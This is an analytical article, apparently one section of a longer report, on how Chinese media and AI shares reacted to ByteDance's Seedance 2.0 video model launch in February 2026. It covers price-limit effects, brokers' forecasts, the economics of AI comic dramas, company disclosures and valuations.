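A limit-up that coincided with the launch of Seedance 2.0 was not necessarily caused by it. Hengdian's shares rose by the 10% limit on four trading days in a row, 29 and 30 January and 2 and 3 February, according to a company notice of 4 February. The last of these was four days before the launch weekend. According to an earlier notice, the shares had risen 48.57% since 20 January, while the Shanghai Composite had fallen 2.39%.

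Hengdian published a much blunter warning on 10 February. Its shares had risen 83.98% in the ten trading days to 9 February, while the index fell 0.23%. The company warned of overheated sentiment and "irrational speculation", and said that its share price was seriously out of line with the state of the business and could fall quickly. Its price-earnings ratio on 6 February was about 230, against about 50 for the media industry. In the same notice, the company said it expected a loss of 26 to 76 million yuan for the last quarter of 2025.

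About four-fifths of this rise came before Seedance. The shares gained 83.98% to reach Monday's limit price of 36.74 yuan, so they must have started at about 19.97 yuan. By Friday 6 February they had already reached 33.40 yuan, a gain of 67%. Monday added 3.34 yuan of the total 16.77 yuan rise.

A simple market-adjusted calculation would nevertheless give Hengdian an abnormal return of 8.6 points on Monday, the same as Perfect World's or Shanghai Film's. But its shares had risen by an average of 5.9% a day over the previous nine trading days, so Monday's 10% rise was only about 4 points above their recent pace. That pace was unlikely to last, so it is a poor forecast, but it shows that Hengdian's shares could reach their daily limit without news from ByteDance.

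Hengdian did not identify a cause for the rally and said that its operations were normal. Zhu recommended the shares on 7 February because the company had invested in at least three of the holiday's films, and did not mention Seedance. The company did not mention AI short dramas in its notice of 10 February or in its notice of 26 February, published after the shares had fallen. In both, it denied involvement in any other theme then popular. Traders may still have added Hengdian to the Seedance group on 9 and 10 February and kept the rally going for two more days, but most of the rally had an earlier cause.

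### How price limits can attract buyers

A limit-up delays part of a share's rise and may also attract new buyers. Seasholes and Wu (2007), in *Predictable behavior, profits, and attention*, give the example of news that makes a company worth 12% more. If investors understood the news perfectly, a share with a 10% limit would open about 2% higher on the second day and stay there. If the limit-up itself attracts buyers, the price will overshoot on the second day and then fall back.

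Seasholes and Wu studied 2,442 cases in Shanghai between 2001 and 2003 in which a share rose by the daily limit, using records that identify each trading account. Individuals were net sellers on the day of the rise and net buyers the next day. In the city of Ningbo, people buying the share for the first time made 66% of purchases on that next day, compared with 48% normally. Prices rose another 0.63% on average, then fell 0.89% over the following five days.

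The extra buying was strongest when five or fewer shares reached their limits on the same day, and it disappeared when more than 100 did. At least eleven shares in the film and drama group closed limit-up on Tuesday 10 February, so each probably attracted less attention than if it had been the only one.

Chen and colleagues found that investors in Shenzhen with more than 10 million yuan in shares tended to buy on the day a stock hit its upper price limit and sell the next day, the earliest the rules allow. If some news justifies a rise of 8%, large investors can push the rise to the 10% limit. Other people will then assume that the limit has held back a bigger rise and pay more the next morning, when the large investors sell to them. This is the "destructive market behavior" of the paper's title. The large investors don't need to plan it together, because they can all see the price rising.

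Prices in Chen and colleagues' sample rose 2.59% in the two days after a limit-up, but after 120 trading days they were 1.21% below the limit-up close. Shares that rose between 9% and 10% without closing at the limit did not keep rising the next morning, which suggests that the limit itself matters. The researchers also studied 119 companies whose daily limit the exchange cut from 10% to 5% after two years of losses or a very low asset value. Large investors began to buy these shares at a 5% rise and sell them the next day only after 5% had become the limit. This is good evidence that the rule causes some of the behaviour, since traders had known of the companies' troubles months earlier.

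These effects are small compared with the price moves of February 2026. An average overshoot of less than 3% cannot by itself explain a 20% rise at COL in one day. It could more plausibly have added to iReader's run, since each limit-up gave traders a reason to expect another. Without records of who bought and sold, nobody can tell how much of the 61% came from this kind of trading.

### Lists of winners

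News reports on the rally named the shares that had already risen most, so they exaggerated the typical reaction. Such a list can show large gains even when the sector as a whole is falling. In the week before the launch, the ten best-performing media shares in Fang's ranking gained an average of 12.1%, although the sector fell 3.24% and Seedance was not yet available to most people.

The lists can also influence prices. *Do Top 10 Lists of Daily Stock Returns Attract Investor Attention?* (Peng, Rao and Wang, 2016) compared Shanghai shares that reached their price limit and appeared in a daily top-ten list with shares that reached the limit but were not listed. The listed shares drew more attention and earned significantly higher abnormal returns.

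A fairer test uses a list written before trading began. On Sunday 8 February, Fang named seven companies that stood to gain from Seedance: China Literature, Shanghai Film, COL, Kunlun Tech, Huace, Huanrui and Rongxin Culture. Closing prices for both Fridays are available for four of them, which gained between 5.8% and 23.5%, or 13.6% on average, while the media sector gained 3.51%. The other three would need to have lost an average of about 10% to bring the average of all seven down to the sector's. Huanrui fell sharply on Thursday, so the average for all seven may well be below 13.6%, but the results still suggest a real reaction among the companies expected to benefit. Fang's recommendation may itself have persuaded some people to buy.

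### Earlier AI launches

Chinese shares had jumped after earlier AI launches, including foreign ones. By 9 February 2023, during the excitement over ChatGPT, shares in CloudWalk and Haitian Ruisheng had risen about 120% and 190% since the start of the year. Both companies then said their business had nothing to do with ChatGPT, according to Caixin's *Shanghai Bourse Probes AI Firms' Stock Surge on Chatbot Fervor* (2023).

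The market's reaction to Sora, OpenAI's video model, is the closest parallel. OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024, while the Chinese exchanges were closed for the Lunar New Year. When they reopened on the 19th, at least five shares rose by 20%, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Stocks Jump by Limit After OpenAI Debuts Text-to-Video Model*. An index of 49 companies linked to Sora rose 11.4% that day, according to China Briefing's *Navigating the Impact of OpenAI’s Sora on China’s AI Industry*, which dates the reopening a day late. The 11.4% is not adjusted for the wider market's movement, and the index contained companies already associated with the theme.

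Two days later the software company Sinodata announced that it would get priority access to Sora through Microsoft, and its shares rose by the daily limit. Within hours the Shenzhen exchange asked what this access meant. The shares opened at the limit again the next morning, according to TechNode's *Sinodata shares max out second day* (2024). Investors in 2026 had a more practical reason to buy, because Chinese producers could use Seedance.

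Li's study of DeepSeek-R1 is more careful because it measures abnormal returns for 152 AI shares. Measured against the CSI 300, the shares gained 5.9% from the launch on 20 January 2025 to the tenth trading day after it, and 3.6% by the twentieth. Li describes the results as consistent across two indexes, but the 3.6% gain becomes a 4.2% loss when measured against the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies. COL is far smaller than a typical CSI 300 company, so a good study of Seedance would need to repeat its calculations with a small-company index.

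Companies that apply AI did worse than those that supply its hardware. Relative to the CSI 300, they were up 4.9% on the tenth day and down 1.4% on the twentieth, while hardware companies were up 28.7%. Studios and owners of web novels resemble the companies that apply AI, since they would use Seedance rather than supply ByteDance with chips. In Taiwan, by contrast, AI shares did better after OpenAI's announcements than shares of similar companies outside the AI theme, and their lead grew over longer windows (Chou, Chen and He, *OpenAI's technological announcements*).

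Li's results are less certain than their very high levels of statistical confidence suggest, because the calculation counts every share on every day as a separate observation. This turns 152 companies over 21 days into 3,192 data points, but the shares rise and fall together, and DeepSeek launched the model only once. The limit-ups of 9 and 10 February 2026 have the same weakness as evidence. Many traders bought the shares as a group, so eleven of them reaching their limits on one afternoon is closer to one observation than to eleven.

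## What securities analysts expected AI video to change

At least eight brokers and banks published research on Seedance between 8 and 13 February. Most expected production to become cheaper, and several expected the owners of stories to benefit most. However, Kaiyuan, BOC International, Guosen and Huaxin, whose notes named most of the shares in the rally, did not estimate how much the model would add to any company's profit.

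### What brokers told investors

Kaiyuan published first, on Sunday 8 February. Fang wrote that the model might mark the "singularity" of AI film and television, meaning a point after which the industry changes very quickly. Fang expected comic dramas and short dramas to adopt the model first, and companies with IP or large audiences to gain most. Fang named seven companies, formally recommending China Literature and Shanghai Film and listing the other five as likely beneficiaries without rating them.

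BOC International, the securities arm of Bank of China, published two notes on Monday 9 February. Su and Zhou (2026), in *Seedance2.0 或将加速漫剧行业发展*, suggested COL, iReader, Decai, the electronics company Zhaochi, and data-centre and chip companies. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Seedance2.0 有望催化 AI 应用反弹*, argued that Seedance could set off a rebound in AI shares because investors had already absorbed the recent bad news and their mood was at a low. This forecast was mainly about investors, so it could come true even if no drama producer earned more.

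Huaxin's note followed on Wednesday. In it, Zhu borrowed a comparison to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their level of technology. The comparison came from Feng Ji, the game developer who had praised the model. Zhu expected AI to move content production from manual work to automation.

In Guosen's report, the most detailed, Zhang and colleagues argued that cheap video would lead to adaptations of the many novels and comics that had been "asleep" in companies' libraries. They therefore wanted investors to stop valuing IP owners by the price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by yearly profit per share, and instead estimate the cash that a steady flow of adaptations would bring in over the years.

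The change of method would make companies with little current profit look more attractive. Before the launch, COL's shares traded at about 340 times analysts' average forecast for its 2026 profit, according to Fang's figures. But a valuation based on future cash needs a forecast of that cash, which Zhang and colleagues did not give.

Huatai expected investors to reassess the digital assets of IP holders, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes public, AI videos welcome the industrialization inflection point* (2026). Guotai Haitong described a leap in AI video from "capable of generation" to "commercially viable", according to Stock News' *AI Video Ushers in Creative Democratization and Industrial Singularity*. Goldman Sachs expected companies that design IP or distribute videos to capture more of the value. It forecast that the global AI video market would grow from $3 billion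 in 2025 to $29 billion in 2030, or about 57% a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *"KUAISHOU-W vs ByteDance" Who is stronger?* (2026).

The recommendation lists were long. Zhu named 21 companies in seven lines of business, from cinemas to exhibition design, but none of the three big owners of web novels. Zhang and colleagues placed 18 companies in their map of the industry. Lists this long nearly always contain some winners, so a few successful picks are weak evidence of insight.

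Zhu rated 12 of the companies "buy", meaning that Huaxin expected them to beat the market by more than 20% over the next year. One was Hengdian, which had warned of irrational speculation in its shares the day before. Closing prices for both Tuesday and Friday are available for 11 of the 12, mostly from Zhu's weekly report of 22 February. Nine of the 11 fell over those three days, and the average change was -6.7%. Hengdian fell 13.6% to 34.90 yuan. Three days is too short to test a one-year forecast, but anyone who followed the note on Wednesday bought after most of the rise.

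Brokers earn commission when clients trade, whether prices rise or fall. Guosen discloses that it may hold and trade the shares its analysts discuss, and may seek investment-banking work from the same companies. Kaiyuan bases its analysts' pay partly on the firm's overall income. These ties are normal in the industry and do not make a forecast wrong, but they are a good reason to check the calculations behind it.

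### The cost of a finished second

The most influential figure of the week was a usable rate of 90%, compared with about 20% for earlier models. Su and Zhou credited it to GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet, and wrote only that the rate might reach 90% for 15-second clips. That evening, Wallstreetcn's summary of BOC International's research put the rate at "over 90%", citing media reports of what several practitioners had said. None of them explained how many clips they had counted or what made a clip usable.

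The effect of the usable rate on cost is simple to calculate:

cost per finished second = price per generated second ÷ usable rate

Wallstreetcn used the example of a 90-minute film that would cost 1,800 yuan to generate if every clip were usable. At a usable rate of 20%, the producer generates five seconds for every one kept, so the film costs 9,000 yuan. At 90%, it costs 2,000 yuan. Raising the rate from 20% to 90% therefore saves 78%, close to the four-fifths that Wallstreetcn reported.

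The percentage saved is the same at any price, as long as the old and new models cost the same per second. If the new model costs twice as much per second, the saving shrinks to 56%, and at 4.5 times as much it disappears.

The saving is also smaller with more cautious estimates of the usable rate. Zhang and colleagues put the old rate at 20% to 30%, and ByteDance's own tests imply a new rate of about 59% if the different faults occur independently. An improvement from 30% to 59% would still cut the cost of a finished second by 49%.

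Zhang and colleagues reported that video models cost between 0.2 and 1 yuan per second to use. The table applies that range and Wallstreetcn's price to a 100-minute drama.

| Price per generated second | Clips at a 20% usable rate | Clips at a 90% usable rate | Saving per drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 yuan | 6,000 yuan | 1,333 yuan | 4,667 yuan |
| 0.33 yuan | 10,000 yuan | 2,222 yuan | 7,778 yuan |
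| 1.00 yuan | 30,000 yuan | 6,667 yuan | 23,333 yuan |

These savings are modest compared with the cost of a whole drama. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a 100-minute AI comic drama cost 80,000 to 120,000 yuan in early 2026. A 78% cut in the cost of clips would save about 8% of a 100,000-yuan budget at Wallstreetcn's price, and 23% at the highest price. Producers still have to pay for scripts, character design, editing and often the rights to the story.

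This calculation leaves out the hours people spend sorting and replacing bad clips, which could be worth more than the clips. According to Zhang and colleagues, a drama took five to eight people 30 to 45 days in early 2025, and one to three people 7 to 14 days in early 2026. The work therefore fell from at least 150 person-days to at most 42. The total budget fell much less, from between 100,000 and 250,000 yuan to between 80,000 and 120,000. Even the lowest 2026 budget, spread over 42 person-days, comes to about 1,900 yuan per person-day. Either the budget covers much more than wages and clips, or the figures for staff and costs describe different kinds of production.

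Advertising can cost far more than production. Zheshang Securities calculated that the return on paid comic dramas had fallen to 1.1, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI reconstructing the content industry + overseas monetization verification* (2026). In this industry, the figure normally means revenue per yuan of advertising. A drama with 1 million yuan of advertising would then bring in 1.1 million, leaving 100,000 yuan, about the size of the production budget, to cover everything else. Saving 7,778 yuan on clips could decide whether such a drama breaks even, but it is only 0.7% of production and advertising costs combined.

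### Cheaper production and profit margins

Investors could bet on five outcomes. Cheaper production might raise profit margins, more output might raise revenue, IP might become scarcer and more expensive, owners of text and images might sell training data to AI developers, and demand for computing might grow. Brokers often combined several of these in one recommendation, although each would benefit different companies.

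Margins would rise as analysts expected only if production is a large part of a company's costs and platforms and viewers keep paying the same when those costs fall.

COL planned to make 1,000 comic dramas in 2026. If each ran for 100 minutes, the company would save about 7.8 million yuan a year on clips at Wallstreetcn's price, or 23 million at the highest price. COL's market value rose by 5 billion yuan in the launch week, more than 200 times the larger saving.

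A far more generous estimate uses the largest fall in costs in Zhang and colleagues' table, from 250,000 yuan per drama in early 2025 to 80,000 in early 2026. That would save COL 170 million yuan a year, and a buyer who expected the saving to last could justify paying 5 billion yuan for it. But COL would have to keep the whole saving, and some of the fall in costs came before Seedance. About 60% of comic-drama producers were already using AI, according to Zheshang.

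If investors had mainly expected wider margins, shares in the companies that spend most on production should have made the largest lasting gains, but they mostly did not. Enlight's shares did well, but its animation made it a special case. Huace's shares lost most of their early gain within days, and shares in Hong Kong drama producers rose only modestly.

### Who keeps the savings

The main weakness of the bet on margins is that every producer could use the same model. If the cost of making a drama falls by 10,000 yuan for every producer, one who cuts the price to a platform by 5,000 yuan will win the order and still earn more than before. Rivals then have to lower their prices too, until most of the 10,000 yuan has gone to the platform. If platforms compete for viewers, they may pass some of it on through more dramas, better pictures or fewer advertisements.

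A producer can keep more of the saving if it has something its rivals lack, such as a popular story or a director who is unusually good with the tools. According to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance releases Seedance2.0 video model* (2026), CITIC Securities argued that comic-drama makers are customers of the model developers and run little risk of being replaced by them. These companies could still earn very little even if they are not replaced.

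ByteDance was well placed to take the savings itself, by charging more for the model or paying less for the dramas on Douyin and Hongguo.

Later reports suggest that ByteDance kept much of the revenue from Seedance. In *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了*, published in July, Zhang and Deng (2026) described Seedance as the first ByteDance AI model to make real money. They cited a press report that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, was 70%. Several people in the AI business guessed 90%. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, replied that the profits were not that high, but the article gives no figure from him. At a 70% margin, a second of video sold for 0.33 yuan would cost ByteDance about 0.10 yuan to supply.

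Zhang and Deng also described two ways ByteDance earned money from AI dramas. Hongguo and Douyin gave the dramas more support, which encouraged producers to buy more video from Volcano Engine. The extra dramas then brought the two platforms more advertising revenue.

Tan disputed drama's importance, calling it a very small part of Seedance's use and pointing to customers in manufacturing, retail and education, according to Phoenix Tech's *字节Seedance2.0毛利率或达90%* (2026). He had a commercial reason to stress wider demand, but if he was right, drama producers had even less influence over the price.

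Producers' position may have improved later in the year. TMTPost's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, published in September, reported that customers had almost no bargaining power in the first half of 2026, but that Seedance's price had begun to fall. It also reported that the AI short-drama market had peaked and that companies in it were not making money. A cheaper model does not help them much if competition also lowers what they earn from each drama.

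Investors could not have known any of this in February, but ByteDance's power over producers was already clear. Zhang and colleagues recommended platforms as well as IP owners for a similar reason. Few investors seem to have followed the advice on platforms. ByteDance, the platform owner with the most to gain, was not listed. Bilibili, which both Guosen and Huaxin had named, gained only about 0.5% over the launch week, and Kuaishou's price changed little.

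### More dramas and more revenue

A company can also profit by selling more dramas, even if it earns no more on each. This assumes that too few dramas, rather than too few viewers, had limited revenue. Su and Zhou cited a DataEye forecast that China's comic-drama audience would grow from about 120 million people in 2025 to 280 million in 2026, which would make room for many new titles.

Faster production also lets a company try more stories, which could be worth far more than the money it saves on clips. Hits earn much of the money in this business, and nobody can reliably predict them. A producer who can finish a drama in two weeks instead of six can test several ideas, drop the failures and extend the successes.

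But rivals can all make more dramas at the same time. DataEye expected the market's value to grow by only 43% in 2026, so if the number of titles doubled, average revenue per title would fall by 29%. Producers would then compete harder for viewers' attention, much of it through advertising. They were already spending more than 20 million yuan a day to promote comic dramas on Douyin in December 2025, according to Zheshang.

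Large producers would probably do better than small ones. The 20 biggest companies received 32% of all comic-drama views in 2025, and only the top five earned a return above 1.2 on paid dramas. Zheshang blamed the low returns on high advertising costs and dramas that were too similar, and expected companies to turn to free viewing and merchandise.

The rise in COL's shares fits the bet on higher output, since the company planned to make far more dramas. Marketing shares, including BlueFocus, barely rose over the week, which fits less well because more dramas should mean more advertising. Zhang and colleagues listed BlueFocus among the companies that would benefit from promoting the dramas. Investors may have thought that Douyin would collect most of the advertising spending directly.

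### Dearer rights to stories

The most common argument among the brokers was that cheaper adaptation would make more novels worth adapting, so producers might compete for the rights and push up their price. This would address the problem of shared savings, because a particular story may belong to only one company even though every producer can use Seedance.

The argument is strongest for stories people already know. More than 60% of the hit comic dramas of the previous six months came from popular IP, according to Zheshang. A well-known title already has an audience, so the producer can spend less on advertising.

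It is much weaker for a whole library. Before the launch, China Literature, ByteDance and iReader had together offered more than 170,000 novels for adaptation. Douyin carried about 60,000 new comic dramas in 2025, and many of those were not adapted from novels. Producers therefore had far more stories available than they could use. An obscure novel may remain cheap because producers can easily replace it with another novel, commission an original script or write one with AI.

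ByteDance offered rights owners generous revenue terms, but platforms often pay well while they are building up a new kind of programme. ByteDance, which has novels of its own, could offer less once it had enough dramas.

This bet still fits the share prices better than any other, since all three owners of web novels ended the week with large gains. Vobile, a Hong Kong company that Zhu recommended for the value of trading digital copyrights, rose 37% over the week, and the mainland's trading rules cannot explain that gain.

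Shanghai Film is a less clear case because it owns classic animated films but also runs cinemas. It works with ByteDance's Jimeng app, and both Fang and Zhang recommended it for its IP. Its shares gained 9.9% over the week but lost about 9% between Tuesday and Friday, much as the cinema operators' shares did.

### Selling training data

Developers train video models on huge collections of pictures, films and text, so companies that own such material might be able to charge for its use. Their shareholders would benefit only if developers need material they cannot get free or make themselves, and the law requires developers to pay for it. The company must also own the right to license the material for training, which does not always come with the right to publish it.

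None of the February notes from Kaiyuan, BOC International, Guosen or Huaxin made this case for buying shares because of Seedance, but some traders who bought Visual China evidently believed it. The idea that good data is valuable has some support. Zhang and Deng quoted a person familiar with the project who credited its success partly to lead researcher Zeng Yan's insistence on a rich supply of training data.

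The launch is also evidence against the bet, because ByteDance had already trained a leading model, apparently without a deal large enough for Visual China to announce. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest collections of video, and its success is as likely to mean that it can do without outside suppliers as that it will soon pay them. The reason to buy novels is even less obvious, because a video model learns mainly from video and descriptions of it.

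Visual China's gain is consistent with investors betting on companies that own images, but investors do not seem to have made the same bet on companies that own text. Publishers own large amounts of text, and their shares rose only about half as much as media shares in general.

### More demand for computing

Generating video takes far more computing than generating text, so Wang and Gao expected suppliers of chips, storage and cloud services to benefit too. Their forecast assumes that lower costs will lead people to make much more video, but it does not depend on which drama producers succeed, because they all need computing.

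When a larger share of generated video is usable, producers throw away less, so at first they generate less in total. If the usable share rose from 20% to 90%, they would have to make 4.5 times as much finished video to generate as many seconds as before.

That could happen, since cheaper video attracts new uses and each second of video may also need more computing than before. Zhang and Deng reported that ByteDance chose to train a much larger model than some of its researchers thought safe, and that Zeng argued for at least 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Larger models generally cost more to run. But some of the extra spending could go to suppliers outside China or to ByteDance's own data centres, and the listed companies would benefit only from the rest.

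Share prices reveal little about this bet. The STAR 50 index, which includes several chip makers, rose far less than film shares over the launch week. Companies such as Cambricon, a chip designer on Su and Zhou's list, also sell to customers who run chatbots and other AI services, so one new video model would affect their expected sales much less than it might affect a small drama producer's.

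## What the companies disclosed about their AI video business

In warnings issued on the evening of Thursday 12 February, iReader and Decai disclosed how small their AI drama businesses were. iReader expected AI short dramas to bring in at most 1% of its main-business revenue for 2025, and Decai had earned nothing from them. COL had a real AI drama business but was losing far more money than iReader. Company filings also allow an estimate of the extra profit needed to justify the week's share prices, and they identify some of the people who sold shares.

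### iReader and Decai

iReader's reading app was no longer its main business. Short dramas and other spin-offs from its novels had become its largest line by the end of 2025, according to iReader's *2025 年年度业绩预告* (2026), a profit forecast published in January. Expansion at home and abroad had pushed up spending, and the company expected to lose 195 million yuan for the year after earning 49 million in 2024. Since AI short dramas made up no more than 1% of revenue, nearly all of the drama business that investors were buying had grown without them.

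In its first notice, dated Wednesday 11 February, iReader denied any link to themes then popular in the market and did not give the 1% figure. The next day it acknowledged the interest in AI short dramas and published the figure. Its business had not changed overnight, so the standard denial was a poor guide to what the company did.

Ye reported that Decai, the construction company, expected a 2025 profit of 51 to 61 million yuan, which it credited mainly to urban-renewal projects and better debt collection. Its connection to comic dramas was a 51% stake in Qixiang Wuxian, a Fuzhou company founded on 5 December 2025. In a risk notice on 12 February, Decai said Qixiang Wuxian had few staff, 3 million yuan of paid-in capital, and no orders or revenue.

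Decai's shares had risen 46.4% in four days, valuing the company at 6.07 times its net assets (assets minus debts). Judging by the ratios in a later filing, those net assets were about 1.55 billion yuan, so Decai's market value had grown by roughly 3 billion yuan, about a thousand times the capital paid into the drama unit. Like Hengdian, Decai warned of irrational speculation.

The warnings had no consistent effect on prices. Decai had already disclosed after trading on Wednesday that the unit had no orders or revenue, and its shares rose by the limit again on Thursday. They began to fall after its second warning, losing 20 percentage points relative to the index over 13, 24 and 25 February, according to Decai's next notice. iReader also issued its warning on Thursday evening, and its shares rose by the limit on Friday.

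These notices are good evidence of the revenue the companies had already earned, but share prices depend on future profits. Revenue that starts at 1% of a company's total and doubles every year would reach about 14% after four years if its other revenue stayed the same. A small AI business therefore does not prove that a share price is wrong, though it does show how much growth buyers needed to justify the price.

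Decai's unit earned only 67,000 yuan in the first quarter of 2026, but in May Decai guaranteed a 20 million yuan credit line for it with Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. In July the two companies raised the line to 50 million yuan. According to Decai's July notice, about 10 million yuan of the guarantee was already in use, and the unit had 30 days to pay each bill. The unit had apparently become a sizeable ByteDance customer within months of reporting no business at all, but that doesn't show whether it could sell its dramas for more than they cost.

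Jiecheng's shares gained 36% over the launch week, and its notice of 10 February drew attention to a slightly shrinking business. Revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was 2.05 billion yuan, down 2.9% from a year earlier. The company earned 190 million yuan in 2025, a fifth less than the year before, according to Wang Xiaoxuan's report for China Post Securities. Jiecheng licenses films and television series to broadcasters and websites, and holds rights to more than 100,000 hours of material. Investors may have hoped that AI would make the old material worth reusing, but the company's results did not yet show this.

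### COL's growth and losses

COL was growing quickly, and all of the growth came from outside its original web novel business. The figures in the table come from COL's annual report, *2025 年年度报告*, published in April 2026.

| Line of business | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web novels and related services | 686 million yuan | 673 million yuan | −1.8% |
| Short dramas and spin-offs, including merchandise | 398 million yuan | 896 million yuan | +125.0% |
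| Other | 75 million yuan | 87 million yuan | +16.2% |
| Total | 1,159 million yuan | 1,657 million yuan | +42.9% |

COL lost 671 million yuan in 2025, compared with 243 million in 2024. About 70% of the 2025 loss came from FlareFlow, a short-drama app launched overseas that April, which lost 473 million yuan on revenue of 352 million. By September, FlareFlow ranked eighth by revenue among short-drama apps outside China, according to COL's draft Hong Kong prospectus. COL's selling expenses doubled to 953 million yuan, or 58% of its revenue, mainly because of overseas promotion.

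Investors knew the rough size of the loss before the rally, because COL had forecast on 13 January that it would lose 580 to 700 million yuan. The next day it published a risk notice because its shares had risen 53.9% since 5 January. Traders had linked the company to another theme, generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means getting a brand mentioned in chatbots' answers, and COL had to explain that GEO was not part of its main business. Some February buyers may therefore have known COL as a share that moved sharply on AI news.

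COL reported that its AI comic dramas had earned "tens of millions" of yuan in nine months, which means less than 100 million and therefore under 6% of the year's revenue. It had used AI in more than 250 of them. If they earned between 20 and 100 million yuan in total, each brought in an average of about 80,000 to 400,000 yuan. Guosen estimated that a 100-minute AI comic drama cost 100,000 to 250,000 yuan to make in early 2025. COL's description is too vague to tell whether it made a good profit on its dramas or lost money.

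Some of the savings investors expected from Seedance had already happened. COL reported that earlier tools had cut its production cost per minute of 3D animation by more than 75% by the end of 2025. The company later added Seedance 2.0 to its production software, alongside other models.

COL also pays royalties to authors, which rose 47% in 2025 to 255 million yuan, and its annual report lists rising prices for good rights as a risk. Brokers who expected AI to make stories more valuable usually counted this as a gain for COL, but authors will receive part of that gain if they can demand more for adaptation rights.

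### The profit that COL's rise required

A simple formula gives the extra profit that would justify the 5 billion yuan that COL gained in market value during the launch week:

extra profit in the first year = rise in market value × (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the yearly return that investors demand for holding a share this risky. If they demand 10% and the extra profit never grows, COL must earn 500 million yuan more every year, indefinitely, than investors had expected before the launch. If the extra profit grows by 5% a year, it can start at 250 million yuan. The next table shows the extra profit needed for different required returns and growth rates.

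| Required return | No growth | 3% growth a year | 5% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 600 million yuan | 450 million yuan | 350 million yuan |
| 10% | 500 million yuan | 350 million yuan | 250 million yuan |
| 8% | 400 million yuan | 250 million yuan | 150 million yuan |

Even the lowest of these figures is higher than COL's profit in any of the previous three years. The company made a profit only in 2023, when it earned 89 million yuan, and without one-off items it would have lost 38 million yuan that year.

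The formula assumes steady growth forever, which does not suit a young business. If the extra profit instead grows by 30% a year for five years and then stays level, with a required return of 10%, it could start at 169 million yuan but would have to reach 628 million by the sixth year. A later start raises the profit required, to 732 million yuan a year if it begins in the fifth year and never grows.

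Lower production costs alone could not save COL 500 million yuan. Its film and television costs were 215 million yuan in 2025, so even if AI had made every production free, it would have saved less than half of the 500 million. Ending FlareFlow's losses would raise annual profit by 473 million yuan, but most investors presumably expected those losses to end at some point, so the earlier share price would already have reflected that. Cheaper video also does little to reduce the cost of advertising the app.

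If COL kept 10% of its additional revenue as profit, it would therefore need another 5 billion yuan of revenue a year, three times its total revenue in 2025. A forecast in the draft prospectus makes this seem less far-fetched. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan expected China's market for AI comic dramas to grow from 8 billion yuan in 2024 to 92.3 billion in 2029, and COL would need 5.4% of the 2029 market. By comparison, it held 1.6% of China's web-novel market in 2024. The forecast is probably optimistic, because COL paid 500,000 yuan for it and it appears in a document meant to attract investors.

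Some of the analysts' forecasts for COL were also out of date. In the table Fang published on 23 February, analysts on average expected COL to earn 0.09 yuan per share in 2026, or about 66 million yuan in total. But the same table showed an expected loss of 0.27 yuan per share for 2025, or about 200 million yuan, although COL itself had forecast a loss roughly three times as large six weeks earlier. The 2026 forecast was probably out of date too, which would make any price-earnings ratio based on it too low.

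COL may still have been fairly priced. The 500 million yuan is an average across possible futures, and by this arithmetic a one-in-five chance of an extra 2.5 billion a year is worth the same. Buyers could therefore defend the price if they thought AI drama might become a very large industry with COL among its leaders, even if they considered that unlikely. But COL's results were far from enough to show whether the chance was one in five or one in fifty.

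### The same calculation for other companies

COL was not the most extreme case. The next table covers five companies, assuming a 10% required return and no growth. Each rise in market value is calculated from the closing price and weekly gain in the brokers' reports and the company's number of shares. Enlight's share count and profit forecast come from a broker's report, *Seedance2.0 利好头部动画 IP，公司未来项目储备充足* (He, 2026). The market values and average analyst profit estimates for Shanghai Film and Huace come from Huatai Research (2026).

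| Company | Rise in market value, 6 to 13 February | Extra yearly profit required | Profit or loss for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlight | 19.8 billion yuan | 1,980 million yuan | 1,500 to 1,900 million yuan (company forecast) |
| iReader | 6.3 billion yuan | 630 million yuan | Loss of 195 million yuan (company forecast) |
| COL | 5.0 billion yuan | 500 million yuan | Loss of 671 million yuan |
| Shanghai Film | 1.3 billion yuan | 130 million yuan | 218 million yuan (analysts' estimate) |
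| Huace | 1.0 billion yuan | 100 million yuan | 193 million yuan (analysts' estimate) |

iReader would have to earn an extra 630 million yuan a year, about 13 times its entire profit in 2024. Enlight was highly profitable, but its rise in value still required more extra profit than it had earned in an exceptional year. Its forecast for 2025 was at least five times its 2024 profit of about 290 million yuan. The holiday box office could not fill the gap. *Pegasus 3*, the most successful film of the holiday, had brought Enlight 43 to 53 million yuan of revenue by 23 February, according to He.

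At Tuesday's closing price, Huace would have needed about 440 million yuan of extra profit a year to justify its rise, more than twice what analysts thought it had earned in 2025. By Friday, it would have needed 100 million.

Under the no-growth version of the calculation, even an ordinary price rise requires a large increase in profit if the share is expensive. A 10% rise, which is common in the sector, would require a company trading at 50 times its yearly profit to increase that profit by half. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing companies than for judging any one of them. Under this calculation, the price rises at iReader and COL required a much larger change in the business than those at Huace and Shanghai Film.

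### Who sold during the rally

The largest sale on record was by Beijing Liangzi Yuedong, a company in ByteDance's group, which cut its stake in iReader to just under 5%. It is wholly owned by Douyin Co., ByteDance's main company in mainland China. It had sold 1.1 million iReader shares one day in November, at less than 22 yuan each. It sold the other 4.3 million between 9 and 12 February, at prices from 25.69 to 34.20 yuan, according to the shareholding report it signed on 13 February. The lowest and highest prices match iReader's daily price limits on 9 and 12 February. The February sales would have brought in between 111 and 147 million yuan.

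iReader had announced the plan on 14 January, so ByteDance had planned the sale before Seedance 2.0 was public. The plan allowed the firm to sell up to 1% of iReader from 5 February, and the announcement gave the firm's own needs as the reason. The firm reported no sales on 5 or 6 February, the first two days on which it could sell, and did not explain why it started on the 9th. It had almost completed the plan by Thursday and intended to keep reducing its stake over the following year.

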